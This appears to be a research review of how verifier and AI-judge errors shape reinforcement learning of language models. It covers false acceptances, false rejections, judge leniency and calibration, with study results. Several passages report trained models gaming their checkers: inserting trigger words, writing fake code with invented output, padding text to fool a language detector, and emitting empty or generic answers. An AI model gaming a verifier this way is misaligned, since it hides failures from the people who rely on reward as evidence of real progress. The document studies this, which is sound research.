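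*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested errors of this kind on adding and subtracting decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, because the researchers could check every answer exactly. They then deliberately added errors. Some were random, and others depended systematically on a word, a format, the language or the size of the numerical mistake. The main models were Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, trained for 500 steps with four answers per question.

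The researchers sorted the training runs into four outcomes:

- **Ideal:** the verifier makes essentially no errors and accuracy rises as far as the model can take it.
- **Delay:** accuracy rises more slowly but ends up at a similar level.
- **Plateau:** accuracy rises and then stops well short of that level.
- **Collapse:** accuracy falls, in some runs almost to zero.

The table shows how often the trained models solved new problems on the first attempt.

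| Verifier used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Perfect | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common equation format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that don't use it | 85.1% | 84.6% |
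| Accepts answers within 10% of the right number | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The random errors mostly delayed learning, as the theory predicts, and so did the systematic false rejections. But two of the OLMo runs finished about 9 and 14 points below the run with a perfect verifier, so "delayed" understates the effect on them. OLMo lost more from random false rejections and Qwen slightly more from random false acceptances, so these runs don't show that either error is generally worse.

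The systematic false acceptances did far more damage. When the verifier accepted answers within a margin of the right number, its false-acceptance rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. Almost every answer then earned a reward, so the model had little to learn from. Qwen's plateaus are also less impressive than they look, because the untrained model already solved 53.3% of the problems with less random sampling.

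### False rejections that the generator can avoid

A generator that loses reward for a format can stop using it. In the run where the verifier rejected a common equation format, the model first dropped the format. After that, the verifier's verdicts were correct, and the model learned the arithmetic from them.

In a more extreme case, the researchers used a checker that rejected every correct answer written in English. At first it rejected nearly all correct answers, so the models had almost no reward to learn from. Once they found outputs that could pass, the rejection rate fell quickly and accuracy then improved, though after a longer delay than in the format runs. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that made the language-detection software misclassify its answers.

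Egashira and colleagues count both as delays because they measure only whether the arithmetic is right. A user who wanted a readable answer in English would see lasting damage. The models still learned the task, but the false rejections led them to develop unwanted habits, and OLMo's habit was a way of fooling the checker.

Both models could also avoid these rejections without giving up correct answers. If a verifier rejects everything in some domain, the generator has nothing to change and learns nothing there. This resembles a sceptical default applied to correct answers that the generator cannot make any clearer. (The false rejections of ordinary answer checkers also cost some final accuracy.)

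### Why some false acceptances cause collapse

The verifier accepted any answer that contained the word "Certainly" or "python". The models did more than add the word to their usual answers. They opened with "Certainly" and then did mostly correct arithmetic, but with "python" they wrote something that looked like code, followed by a made-up output containing an arbitrary number.

The collapse happened even though J cannot be negative for a verifier that accepts every correct answer, since ρ− = 0 and J = 1 − ρ+. The rule about the sign of J fails here because a generator learns ways of responding and only partly controls whether a response is correct. Careful arithmetic earned a reward only when the result was right, but fake code always earned one.

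*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses this situation for any verifier that accepts all correct answers and some wrong ones. As reward rises, correctness falls if the share of accepted answers that are wrong grows fast enough. For example, if the acceptance rate rises from 40% to 60% while the wrong share of accepted answers rises from 10% to 50%, correct answers fall from 36% to 30% of all answers.

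In the analysis, two effects change the share of wrong answers. First, accepted errors contribute to each training update in proportion to how common they are, so an increase in them can lead to further increases. Second, a change that makes correct answers more likely than rejected ones may make accepted errors even more likely. This second effect can also work in the opposite direction and, if strong enough, reduce accepted errors.

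Moya and colleagues also prove that nobody can detect accepted errors from the training record alone. The record of prompts, answers and verdicts would look the same if every accepted answer were correct. Rising reward under a permissive default is therefore weak evidence of progress unless someone checks a sample of the accepted answers by other means.

To find out when a trigger leads to collapse, Egashira and colleagues trained OLMo with 51 different three-word phrases, one per run. Two properties of a phrase, both measured before training, largely explained the results. Its initial frequency is the share of the model's answers that already contained it. Its conditional advantage is the average score that answers containing it would get from a perfect verifier under GRPO. This is positive if those answers tend to be better than the others for the same question, and negative if worse. Four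 of the runs illustrate the combinations.

| Phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% | To repeat the prompt without answering |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% | To use the phrase while doing correct sums |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% | To answer correctly without the phrase |
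| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% | To use the phrase while doing correct sums |

Common phrases that went with bad answers led to collapse. Phrases that went with good answers led to a plateau, even when they were rare at first, because they spread along with the correct answers. Rare phrases that went with bad answers disappeared before they could do harm.

The same verifier can therefore affect different generators differently. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote the word "python" during training, so that trigger had no effect on it. But it collapsed under most of the verifiers that accepted near misses, probably because it could already produce nearly correct answers.

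For a single question, the conditional advantage of unclear answers is negative exactly when they are correct less often than answers in general. Rejecting unclear answers by default gives the larger J under the same condition. If the trigger experiments carry over, accepting them by default in that case risks collapse when they are common. When unclear answers are correct more often than average, accepting them gives the larger J but may still leave the generator on a plateau. If the generator can learn to give the same answers clearly, rejecting the unclear ones would only delay learning.

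That inference goes beyond what the experiments tested. The researchers specified the error patterns by hand on one arithmetic task, and a trigger word is much easier to add or drop than a vague argument. The main results held across three repeated runs and in a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo.

The error rate alone would not have predicted these outcomes. When the researchers changed the verifier that accepted answers close to the right number so that it accepted near misses on only one side, either too high or too low, it made strictly fewer errors but produced worse results, apparently because it pushed the models to overestimate or underestimate. In another comparison, the verifier accepted "python" answers only some of the time. When it accepted them 80% of the time, training was badly delayed but did not fully collapse, and at 50% the models stopped exploiting the word.

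### A leaky test suite that did little damage

Real verifiers make errors that nobody designed, and these can be much less harmful. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied the tests that come with MBPP, a set of short Python problems. Each problem has about three tests, so some wrong programs pass. An extended version has about 105 per problem. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 problems, five times with the original tests as the verifier and five times with the additional tests instead. Zhang preregistered the study, fixing the main analyses before collecting the data.

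The original tests gave 8.37 points more reward during training, but the models trained on them solved only 0.20 percentage points fewer new problems, with a 90% interval from 0.42 points better to 0.74 points worse. The models also did not learn to exploit weaknesses in the original tests. The share of accepted programs that failed the additional tests was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. Two further model families showed no growth in this share, even in runs twice as long, although one of those checks could have missed a modest rise.

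Zhang examined all 2,821 accepted programs that failed the additional tests and found that about 48% were actually wrong. Most of the others failed for reasons such as faulty additional tests or time limits. Many wrong programs were still rewarded. In about 12% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program had failed the additional tests, so only programs that failed those tests were rewarded in those groups.

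The damage was probably limited because there was no general trick to learn. The word "python" worked on every sum, but a wrong program that passes three tests for one problem is usually useless for the next. In the largest group of confirmed errors, all 55 programs were different. The untrained models already wrote the same kinds of wrong program, and Zhang concludes that the weak tests let existing mistakes through without teaching new ones.

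The study does not rule out some harm. Training improved the models by only 2.3 to 2.9 points on new MBPP problems, so a loss of 0.74 points would be more than a quarter of the gain. In the main model family, scores on new problems with weak tests rose about 1.6 points less under the original tests, but that analysis was not preregistered and another family showed the opposite. The models were small and the programs short. A stronger model working on longer tasks might find a weakness that many tests share, such as a way to make any test script report success.

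### Structure matters more than rate

Gupta and Joshi's survey, published in October 2026, includes all three experiments. It mainly concludes that an error's structure affects training more than its frequency does. Random errors usually only delay learning. False acceptances that the generator can learn to trigger cause plateaus or collapse, sometimes even when they are rare at first. Systematic errors that the generator cannot trigger reduce accuracy gradually or have a limited effect, and Gupta and Joshi place Zhang's leaky tests in this group.

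This distinction resolves several apparent contradictions. In one study in the survey, a Qwen model scored 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark when researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% when they flipped none. Another study found noisy data destructive, but its noise consisted of wrong reference answers taken from the model's own mistakes. Those errors all reinforce mistakes the model already tends to make, and they lowered the score by 1.5 points when they affected 10% of the questions and by 9.8 points when they affected all of them.

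Exploitable errors also occur in verifiers that nobody has tampered with. When a generator was trained against an AI judge that tended to accept generic openings, 94% of its outputs became the words "Thought Process:". Against another judge, 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, and most of the outputs that the judge wrongly accepted were empty. Accepting these outputs, which contained nothing to judge, was enough to cause the collapses. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) learns only from rejections when a verifier's rejections are reliable but its acceptances are not.

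The rate of each kind of error still matters, and random errors are not always mild. A Llama model collapsed when researchers flipped the rewards on 30% of the questions, even though J was still 0.4. In a study with a fixed training budget and a penalty for moving away from the original model, random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model.

The evidence is also narrow. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a generator, 44 used a Qwen model, most of the tasks were mathematical, and several central results come from a single run or one generator-judge pair. Results from Qwen models do not always hold for other models. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards, which have a J of zero, still raised its score on a standard mathematics benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse.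 One proposed explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the benchmark, since it could complete more than half of the problems when given the first 60% of their text.

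## Which way do AI judges lean when a case is unclear?

Most AI judges lean towards accepting, but the lean varies a great deal between models. It also depends on whether the judge has the correct answer, how good the generator is and what the prompt tells the judge to do.

### Judges that have the correct answer

The judges in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* graded answers by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to questions from Humanity's Last Exam. This was an easy version of the task, because they could compare each answer with the verified one. The 60 judges were right 96.5% of the time on average, and the worst was right 92.7% of the time. Most of their errors (1,004 of 1,267) were on the 47 ambiguous items, where fewer than 90% of the judges agreed.

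Vaugrante and Hagendorff measure leniency as the share of errors that are false acceptances. Across all judges this share was 68%, but it varied widely between models. Each model in the table gave about 3,600 verdicts, and the error counts are calculated from the published totals and percentages.

| Judge model | Accuracy | False acceptances | False rejections | Leniency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 94.1% | 208 | 6 | 97.2% |
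| GLM-5.3 | 96.7% | 105 | 16 | 86.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 75 | 33 | 69.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.4% | 57 | 72 | 44.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 95.6% | 65 | 93 | 41.1% |

GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are almost equally accurate, but GLM-5.3 rarely rejects a correct answer, while DeepSeek V4 Pro rejects correct answers more often than it accepts wrong ones. Gemini may have been extremely lenient because it was marking answers from another Gemini model.

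On the ambiguous items, two judges that differed only in their model disagreed 36.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from two coin tosses. Changing only the prompt produced 17.5% disagreement, and changing only the amount of reasoning produced 13.5%. The default verdict in unclear cases therefore depends largely on which model is the judge.

False acceptances made up 78.2% of the errors on ambiguous items, but this doesn't show that the judges as a group favour accepting ambiguous answers. Most of the answers were wrong, which left more room for false acceptances than for false rejections. At least one judge accepted 32 wrong answers and at least one rejected 8 correct ones, so between 32 and 39 of the 47 answers were wrong. If a judge decided by coin toss, between 68% and 83% of its errors would be false acceptances on average, and the overall figure falls within that range.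 Some individual models do clearly favour acceptance. Gemini 3.7 Flash judged only a third of the ambiguous items correctly, and nearly all its errors were acceptances.

### Judges without an answer key

The evidence for a general lean towards acceptance is stronger when the judge has no correct answer to compare with. In *OSReward*, 27 judges decided whether software agents had completed tasks on a computer or phone, based on the last five screenshots and the agent's account of its reasoning and actions. Human annotators had labelled 57% of the 1,019 runs as failures, so deciding by coin toss would produce about 1.3 false acceptances for every false rejection. The judges produced three false acceptances for every false rejection, and the strongest judges produced about two.

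In two-thirds of all the errors, the judge passed a task that the agent had not finished. This was the most common error for every judge, even though the prompt required judges to fail any answer, including a correct one, that the agent had not obtained or checked on the computer.

The benchmark also has a hard set of 284 runs, most of which the human annotators had disagreed on. This set is the closest the study comes to testing unclear cases.

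| Judge | Successes accepted, all runs | Failures caught, all runs | Successes accepted, hard runs | Failures caught, hard runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1% | 88.9% | 69.8% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5 | 86.8% | 87.9% | 43.0% | 64.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 87.2% | 47.7% | 64.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.6% | 79.8% | 86.0% | 44.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 99.8% | 46.3% | 98.8% | 1.5% |

Harder runs affected these judges differently. Qwen3-VL-30B accepted almost everything, while GPT-5, which was balanced on the full set, rejected more than half of the successful hard runs. Claude Opus 4.8 stayed balanced but made many more errors of both kinds. Its accuracy on the hard set was 69.7%, the same as a judge that always answered "fail".

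The researchers trace the leniency to the agent's written account. When they removed it, 22.7% of the verdicts changed. Changing the number or choice of screenshots altered only 5–7%, no more than when they ran the same judge again with some randomness. A failed run that ends with a confident claim of success is therefore likely to pass. (Judges may also mark an answer down for hedged wording, which would reward the same confidence.)

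*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) found a larger imbalance when AI models judged programming feedback. AI models wrote comments on 366 faulty programs by school students, and 14 models judged whether each comment was valid. Human experts had labelled the comments from six of the models that wrote them. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but caught fewer than 25% of the invalid ones.

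This doesn't show in overall accuracy because only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid. A judge with those two rates would be right about 91% of the time, less than the 92.5% it would get by accepting everything. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid comments, 53.5%, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid ones. Its accuracy works out to about 82%, but its Youden's J is 0.37, compared with 0.21 for the more permissive judge. Anyone who picked between them by accuracy on data like these would choose the more permissive one. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* therefore estimates the two error rates separately on answers that humans have also graded, and uses them to correct the reported score.

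### Verifiers that mostly reject

Other kinds of verifier often lean the other way. Gupta and Joshi collected error rates from many studies, including these for mathematics.

| Verifier | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based answer checker | 10.4% | 0% |
| Language model as verifier | 16.2% | 33.6% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model | 39.2% | 2.0% |

The first two rows come from the same benchmark. The language model accepted far more wrong answers than the rule-based checker did, but it also rejected more correct ones, so greater leniency alone doesn't explain the difference.

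Rule-based checkers reject more correct answers when answers can take many forms. They recognised only 35–58% of correct answers to general science questions, compared with 86–93% in mathematics. Acceptance also varies with the checker's configuration. Four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers were given the same set of rewritten answers, all equivalent to the reference, and their acceptance rates ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%.

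The reward model's figures need some caution. Researchers made the wrong answers in that test by corrupting correct ones, so the errors may have been easier to spot than a generator's own mistakes. A reward model also produces a score, so the balance of errors depends on the cut-off used to turn that score into a verdict.

Gupta and Joshi conclude in their survey that whether a verifier tends to wrongly accept or wrongly reject depends on what it checks and who built it. Rules can lean towards accepting if they test only a stand-in for the real goal. One study in the survey found a mathematics checker that accepted answers off by one whenever the reference answer was 10,000 or more. Test suites usually accept too much, but in another study, 61.9% of the tests that language models wrote to repair weak suites were defective and rejected the known correct program.

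### Better generators make errors that are harder to catch

The same judge can lean differently depending on which generator it is judging. In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), one verifier's detection of wrong answers fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the generator grew stronger, a result Gupta and Joshi cite. The study used 15 models both as generators and as verifiers. Each verifier read a problem and a proposed solution, without a reference answer, then reasoned about it and gave a verdict. The researchers counted an unreadable verdict as half an acceptance.

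On mathematics problems, the verifier Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but 83% of those by Qwen3-32B, a much stronger generator. Even if it accepted every correct solution by Qwen3-32B, its J (the acceptance rate for correct solutions minus the rate for wrong ones) would be only 0.17.

The comparison used only problems that every generator had answered incorrectly at least once, so the stronger model's errors did not come from a harder set of problems. The two generators belong to different families, and the stronger one is related to the verifier. These facts may explain some of the drop, but they cannot explain all of it, because nearly all the verifiers showed the same trend in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning.

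Zhou and colleagues attribute the trend to the kinds of mistakes generators make. Weak generators often make visible errors, such as contradicting themselves. A strong generator may overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from there, so its solution looks sound. When the researchers had another model count visible errors, it found fewer in stronger generators' solutions.

Verifiers rejected more correct solutions as problems got harder, but their detection of wrong ones showed no clear trend. Gupta and Joshi report a false-rejection rate of 49.0% in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. Verifiers often solved the problem themselves and compared the results, and on hard problems their own solutions were often wrong. Verifiers made this mistake in 39.1% of the false rejections in the hard set.

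These two effects could pull a training run in opposite directions. The verifier would accept more of a generator's remaining errors as it improves on a fixed set of problems, but would reject more of its correct answers if it moves on to harder ones. However, Zhou and colleagues compared different finished models, and Gupta and Joshi note that researchers have not measured the change directly during reinforcement learning.

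A better judge may not solve the problem. When the generator was strong, GPT-4o was little better at filtering out wrong solutions than Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model. Both models are now old, but newer releases do not necessarily judge better. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared successive releases of MiniMax's models on three sets of paired answers and found no reliable gain in accuracy in any of the nine comparisons.

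Rejecting unclear cases by default offers limited protection against a strong generator's errors. The default applies only to cases the verifier classifies as unclear, and a verifier that finds no fault in a wrong solution may classify it as clearly correct.

### Can an instruction make a judge stricter?

Vaugrante and Hagendorff gave their judges three prompts of increasing length, and the longest made nine of the ten models stricter. Leniency fell from 81.3% with the shortest prompt to 52.4% with the longest. False acceptances fell from about 330 to 249, but false rejections rose from about 76 to 226, so the total number of errors went up.

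The added strictness mostly affected clear cases. Of the 150 extra false rejections, about 125 were on items where at least 90% of the judges agreed. On the ambiguous items, accuracy rose from 61.8% to 66.3%. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra made more than half of the long prompt's false rejections on the clearer items.

The prompt may help explain this, because it told judges to check the reasoning as well as the final answer, and to fail a response for a single critical error even if the final answer looked plausible. A judge that followed this rule could reject a response whose final answer matched the key. The prompt may therefore have changed what the judges counted as correct as well as how they handled doubt.

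*Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026) separated the effects of individual sentences. The study used AI models to grade a 35-point computer vision exam that 570 students had taken. Two humans had graded every exam, and their totals differed by 2.61 points on average.

The standard prompt described the grader as "strict but fair". The harsh version called it "HARSH" and told it to award the minimum defensible score for any task that was incomplete, buggy or at odds with the rubric, and never to give partial credit if the code did not run correctly.

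With the harsh prompt, 14 of 17 open-weight models were off by at least 8 points on average, and three gave almost every student zero. The leading closed models changed much less. GPT-5.5's average error rose from 2.43 to 4.43 points, and Claude Opus 5's from 3.54 to 5.17.

The adjective caused little of the error. When the researchers kept both orders but replaced "HARSH" with "strict", "rigorous" or "fair", the average error changed by 0.94 to 2.15 points, in no consistent direction. Mistral-Small-24B was still wrong by 25 points on average when its prompt said "fair" but kept the two orders. When the researchers kept "HARSH" and removed the orders, the three models they tested stayed within two points of their standard results.

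Either instruction could cause problems on its own. The ban on partial credit was enough to make Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-24B stop grading and give zeros. For Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the instruction to give minimum scores was more damaging.

One possible explanation is that the ban contradicted the rubric, which awarded points for parts of a task. In two runs checked by hand, 20% and 43% of the submissions with a zero had a written explanation listing partial credit. But removing the rubric's point breakdown made the grades worse, so this conflict doesn't explain the whole effect.

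On a machine learning exam with 1,038 students, the same harsh prompt made ten of the 17 open-weight models less accurate and seven more accurate. With the standard prompt, 15 of them had graded this exam too generously, and the harsh prompt partly offset that error. Habibullah and colleagues warn against treating the improvement as evidence of robustness, because the models that improved had been giving scores that were too high.

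An exam grader chooses from a range of scores, so a verifier that can only accept or reject may respond differently. Still, both studies suggest that a general instruction to be strict is a poor way to set a sceptical default, because it can lower scores or raise rejections on clear cases.

### Does a judge's confidence identify the unclear cases?

If a judge's confidence were reliable, developers could apply a default only below a chosen level of confidence. They could also apply the cost-based threshold described earlier. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured confidence in three ways:

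- They asked the judge to state its confidence along with its verdict.
- They asked the same question ten times, with some randomness, and took the share of replies that gave the most common verdict.
- They read the probability that the model assigned to the word or letter expressing its verdict.

To measure a judge's calibration, researchers sort its verdicts into bands by confidence and compare each band's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of verdicts in each band:

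calibration error = Σ (nᵢ / N) × |accuracyᵢ − confidenceᵢ|,

where nᵢ is the number of verdicts in band i and N is the total. Suppose a judge gives 80 verdicts with 95% confidence, of which 70% are right, and 20 verdicts with 60% confidence, of which 60% are right. Its calibration error is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.20, or 20 percentage points. All of it comes from overconfidence in the upper band.

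Tian and colleagues tested 14 models on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs in which one response is correct and the other subtly wrong, and found that most were overconfident. When the models stated their own confidence, the calibration error was about 12 points for Qwen3-235B, which was right 77% of the time, 26 points for GPT-4.1 and 39 points for GPT-4o. The weakest models had accuracies far below the 50% expected from guessing. This suggests that the scoring penalised more than wrong choices, so their even larger calibration errors are hard to interpret.

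Repeating the question did not solve the problem, since GPT-4o's error was 47 points with that method. A likely reason is that a judge that is wrong once will usually be wrong again. When Yang and colleagues tested repeated verdicts from Qwen3 judges, the correlation between errors was between 0.94 and 0.97 on one benchmark. A judge's agreement with itself is therefore weak evidence that it is right.

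Stated probabilities can still be more accurate than token probabilities. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compared them on 490 pairs of responses. The judge's stated probability that the first response was better differed from the observed win rate by 0.12 on average across probability bands, compared with 0.27 for token probabilities. In the band where token probabilities implied a 3% chance that the first response would win, it won 31% of the time. The stated probabilities were also unreliable in the middle of the range. Where the judge put the chance at about 69%, the first response won only 46% of the time.

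A judge's confidence can be useful even when it is badly calibrated. If a judge claimed 99% confidence when it was right and slightly less when it was wrong, it would be badly calibrated, but its confidence would still help identify doubtful cases. Researchers measure this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect signal scores 1 and a useless one 0.5.

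Token probabilities can also fail by this measure. In *VERDI*, Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini check summaries and factual claims against source texts and return its verdict in a structured format. At least 99.4% of the verdict probabilities were above 0.999, and AUROC on three public benchmarks was between 0.37 and 0.52. With three Qwen3.5 models it was between 0.32 and 0.49, so confidence tended to be higher on the errors. One explanation is that these judges write out their analysis first, and that text largely determines which verdict word comes next, whether or not the analysis is right.

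If a developer told such a system to reject any output whose verdict had a probability below 95%, the rule would almost never apply, so the judge would behave as if it had no sceptical default.

The failure is not universal. On seven checks that the job site Indeed uses for its own AI-written text, token probabilities from the same model scored between 0.60 and 0.995 at separating right verdicts from wrong ones. They beat stated confidence on three of the four checks where Qi and colleagues compared the two. These results don't contradict the study of 490 pairs, which measured calibration.

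Qi and colleagues found a more useful signal in the judge's written reasoning. Their method looks for steps that contradict the verdict, conflicting evidence, and quotations that do not appear in the source. It scored between 0.72 and 0.91 on the three public benchmarks. On three of Indeed's checks with GPT-5.4-mini, it flagged 17–23% of the verdicts, which included 71–88% of the errors. It scored only 0.46 on a check for exaggerated promises.

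The method must learn how much weight to give each sign from examples with known answers, and the weights do not always work on other data. With weights learned on one set of factual claims, it scored 0.76 on Indeed's data, but with weights learned on other sets, it scored 0.63 or less when applied elsewhere. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) raises the same concern about simpler corrections that convert a judge's stated confidence into a more accurate probability. Earlier studies had shown that judges' confidence needs correcting, but had not tested whether a correction fitted on one task works on another.

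## What does rejecting by default cost?

The harm from a false rejection depends mainly on how the generator can respond. The harm is small if the generator can earn the reward by presenting the same work differently, as the models in the arithmetic experiments did when they dropped a rejected format. It is large if the generator cannot learn what would have passed, or if the easiest way to pass is to do less.

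### Correct answers that a checker cannot match

*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how often rule-based checkers reject correct answers. The researchers had a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model answer more than 250,000 mathematics problems, four times each. Prime Verifier, a widely used checker, rejected about 226,000 answers that were in the required format. Two language models then compared each rejected answer with the reference answer, and the researchers counted it as correct only if both models accepted it. About 87,000 of the rejected answers, or 38.5%, met this standard. The researchers checked 200 of these by hand and found that 199 were correct.

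This figure means that more than a third of the rejected answers were correct, not that the checker rejected more than a third of the correct answers. The model gave about a million answers, so if the checker accepted most of the others, it rejected only around 10% of the correct ones.

The most common cause of the mismatches was ordinary language in either the answer or the reference, as when one has "5 apples" and the other "5". Formatting, such as a missing space, and notation, such as an interval in one and an inequality in the other, were the next most common. Xu and colleagues sorted the mismatches into 31 subcategories, which suggests that writing rules for all of them would be hard.

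These rejections are hard for a generator to learn to avoid, because the form that passes depends on how the reference answer is written, and the generator never sees that answer. When Xu and colleagues trained two Qwen models against the same checker, it wrongly rejected about 20% of all sampled answers throughout training. By the end, it had wrongly rejected at least one answer to about half of the training questions.

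### Why hard questions lose the most

GRPO provides no learning signal when every answer in a group gets the same reward, so if a checker rejects all the correct answers in a group, the generator learns no more than if it had failed to solve the problem.

Suppose the generator answers a question correctly with probability s, and the checker randomly rejects a share r of correct answers and accepts no wrong ones. The chance that a group of n answers earns at least one reward is

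1 − (1 − s(1 − r))ⁿ.

The table applies this to groups of eight.

| Answers correct | Groups with a reward, no false rejections | Groups with a reward, half of correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34% | 18% |
| 20% | 83% | 57% |
| 50% | 99.6% | 90% |

When only 5% of answers are correct, a group rarely contains more than one correct answer, so a single false rejection usually removes the group's whole training signal. A false rejection does less harm when half the answers are correct, because the checker will usually accept at least one of the group's other correct answers.

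Real false rejections are less random than this. If a reference answer has an unusual form, the checker may reject every correct answer to that question. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 among a verifier's errors on eight answers to the same question, although the question's difficulty may explain part of it. Verifiers that work without a reference also reject far more correct answers on hard questions than on easy ones, which makes the loss on hard ones worse.

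Xu and colleagues measured the effect on 5,000 difficult questions with eight answers each. Early in training, 50% of the questions had no correct answer according to the checker, compared with 35% according to the language models' labels. About three in ten of the questions the checker marked as having no correct answer therefore had at least one. The gap narrowed later, so the loss was greatest when the model had the fewest successes to learn from.

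Xu and colleagues' theoretical argument compares training steps with correct rewards to steps with false rejections. They measure learning by how much a step changes the model's distribution of answers, using the KL divergence between the model before and after the step. They prove that the change is always larger with correct rewards, assuming that these rewards raise the success rate at every step but never double it. The theorem doesn't show how much learning is lost to false rejections, and a larger change is not always an improvement, so their training results are stronger evidence.

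### What repairing the checker gained

TinyV is a 1.5-billion-parameter model that rechecks the answers the checker rejects. It takes the question, the reference answer and the final answer, and predicts whether the final answer is correct. Using it added about 6% overhead to training. Xu and colleagues trained two models on 5,000 questions that had already produced false rejections, one with the checker alone and the other with TinyV added.

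| Test | Qwen2.5-7B, checker alone | Qwen2.5-7B, with TinyV | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, checker alone | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with TinyV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6% | 68.7% | 62.7% | 69.1% |
| MATH | 72.4% | 73.4% | 79.8% | 80.8% |
| AMC | 44.6% | 43.4% | 48.2% | 53.0% |
| Olympiad Bench | 31.7% | 32.4% | 38.0% | 37.0% |

Most of the gain was on HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 questions that the researchers chose because their answers are hard to verify. The average gain over the other three tests was only 0.2 points for one model and 1.6 for the other. The researchers marked those tests with the rule-based checker, so they may have missed some improvement. But they had also picked training questions on which the checker fails, and the models would probably gain less from an ordinary training set.

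Developers can also avoid the problem by training only on questions with simple answers. When Xu and colleagues did this, the two models scored 53.0% and 55.8% on HardVerify-Math, several points below the models trained on harder-to-check questions with the unrepaired checker. The two sets of questions may differ in other ways, but for this kind of problem, discarding questions the checker can't handle seems to lower scores more than tolerating its mistakes.

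A generator can learn to exploit a more permissive check. In one comparison that Gupta and Joshi cite, training against a rule-based checker lowered a generator's final accuracy somewhat. A generator trained against a fine-tuned AI verifier learned to exploit the verifier, and its reward began to diverge from its true accuracy around step 450. TinyV checks only the final answer, which gives a generator less to exploit, but longer training might still expose a weakness.

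### Rejecting a correct step

A verifier can also check a solution one step at a time. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) analyses a system in which a generator proposes a step and the verifier either accepts it or has the generator propose another. If the verifier rejects too many proposals in a row, the system outputs "I don't know".

Suppose a solution needs ten steps and each proposed step has a 50% chance of being right. Without a verifier, the generator gets all ten right about 0.1% of the time. With a perfect verifier and up to 14 tries per step, it succeeds more than 99.9% of the time. If the verifier also rejects half of the correct steps at random, success falls to about 84%, but allowing 28 tries per step raises it to 99.7%.

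Random false rejections mostly waste time, whereas a false acceptance adds an error to the solution that later steps may build on. Balcan and colleagues conclude that false rejections are often less harmful, especially in fields such as law and medicine.

Trying again doesn't help if the verifier always rejects the only correct next step. It can also fail if a rejection changes what the generator proposes next. In one of the paper's constructions, the generator starts a hard problem with either a step that is certainly right or an ambiguous one. If the verifier rejects an ambiguous step that is wrong, the generator switches to the right one. But if the verifier rejects a correct step, the generator proposes a wrong step from then on, so the system must either accept an error or give up. Similarly, a student whose teacher calls a correct lemma false might abandon a sound approach for one that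 cannot work.

In a second construction, the generator can recover from a false rejection, but half of its proposals after one are a particular wrong step that it would otherwise almost never suggest. A verifier that has learned only from an expert's correct verdicts has probably never seen that step and may accept it, so one false rejection can lead to a false acceptance.

Balcan and colleagues prove that a verifier trained on m of the expert's sessions, with n ambiguous steps to learn, either rejects correct steps at a fixed rate however long it trains, or accepts wrong steps at a rate proportional to n/m. If it trains on sessions that include its own mistakes, corrected by an expert, the rate of wrong acceptances can fall to about 1/m. These are worst cases built for a proof, and they do not test whether language models behave this way.

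### How many false rejections one false acceptance can save

The paper also proves how many mistakes a verifier may have to make while it learns which steps are valid. After each verdict, an expert reveals the correct one. In the simplest example, exactly one of n possible steps is wrong, and the verifier doesn't know which.

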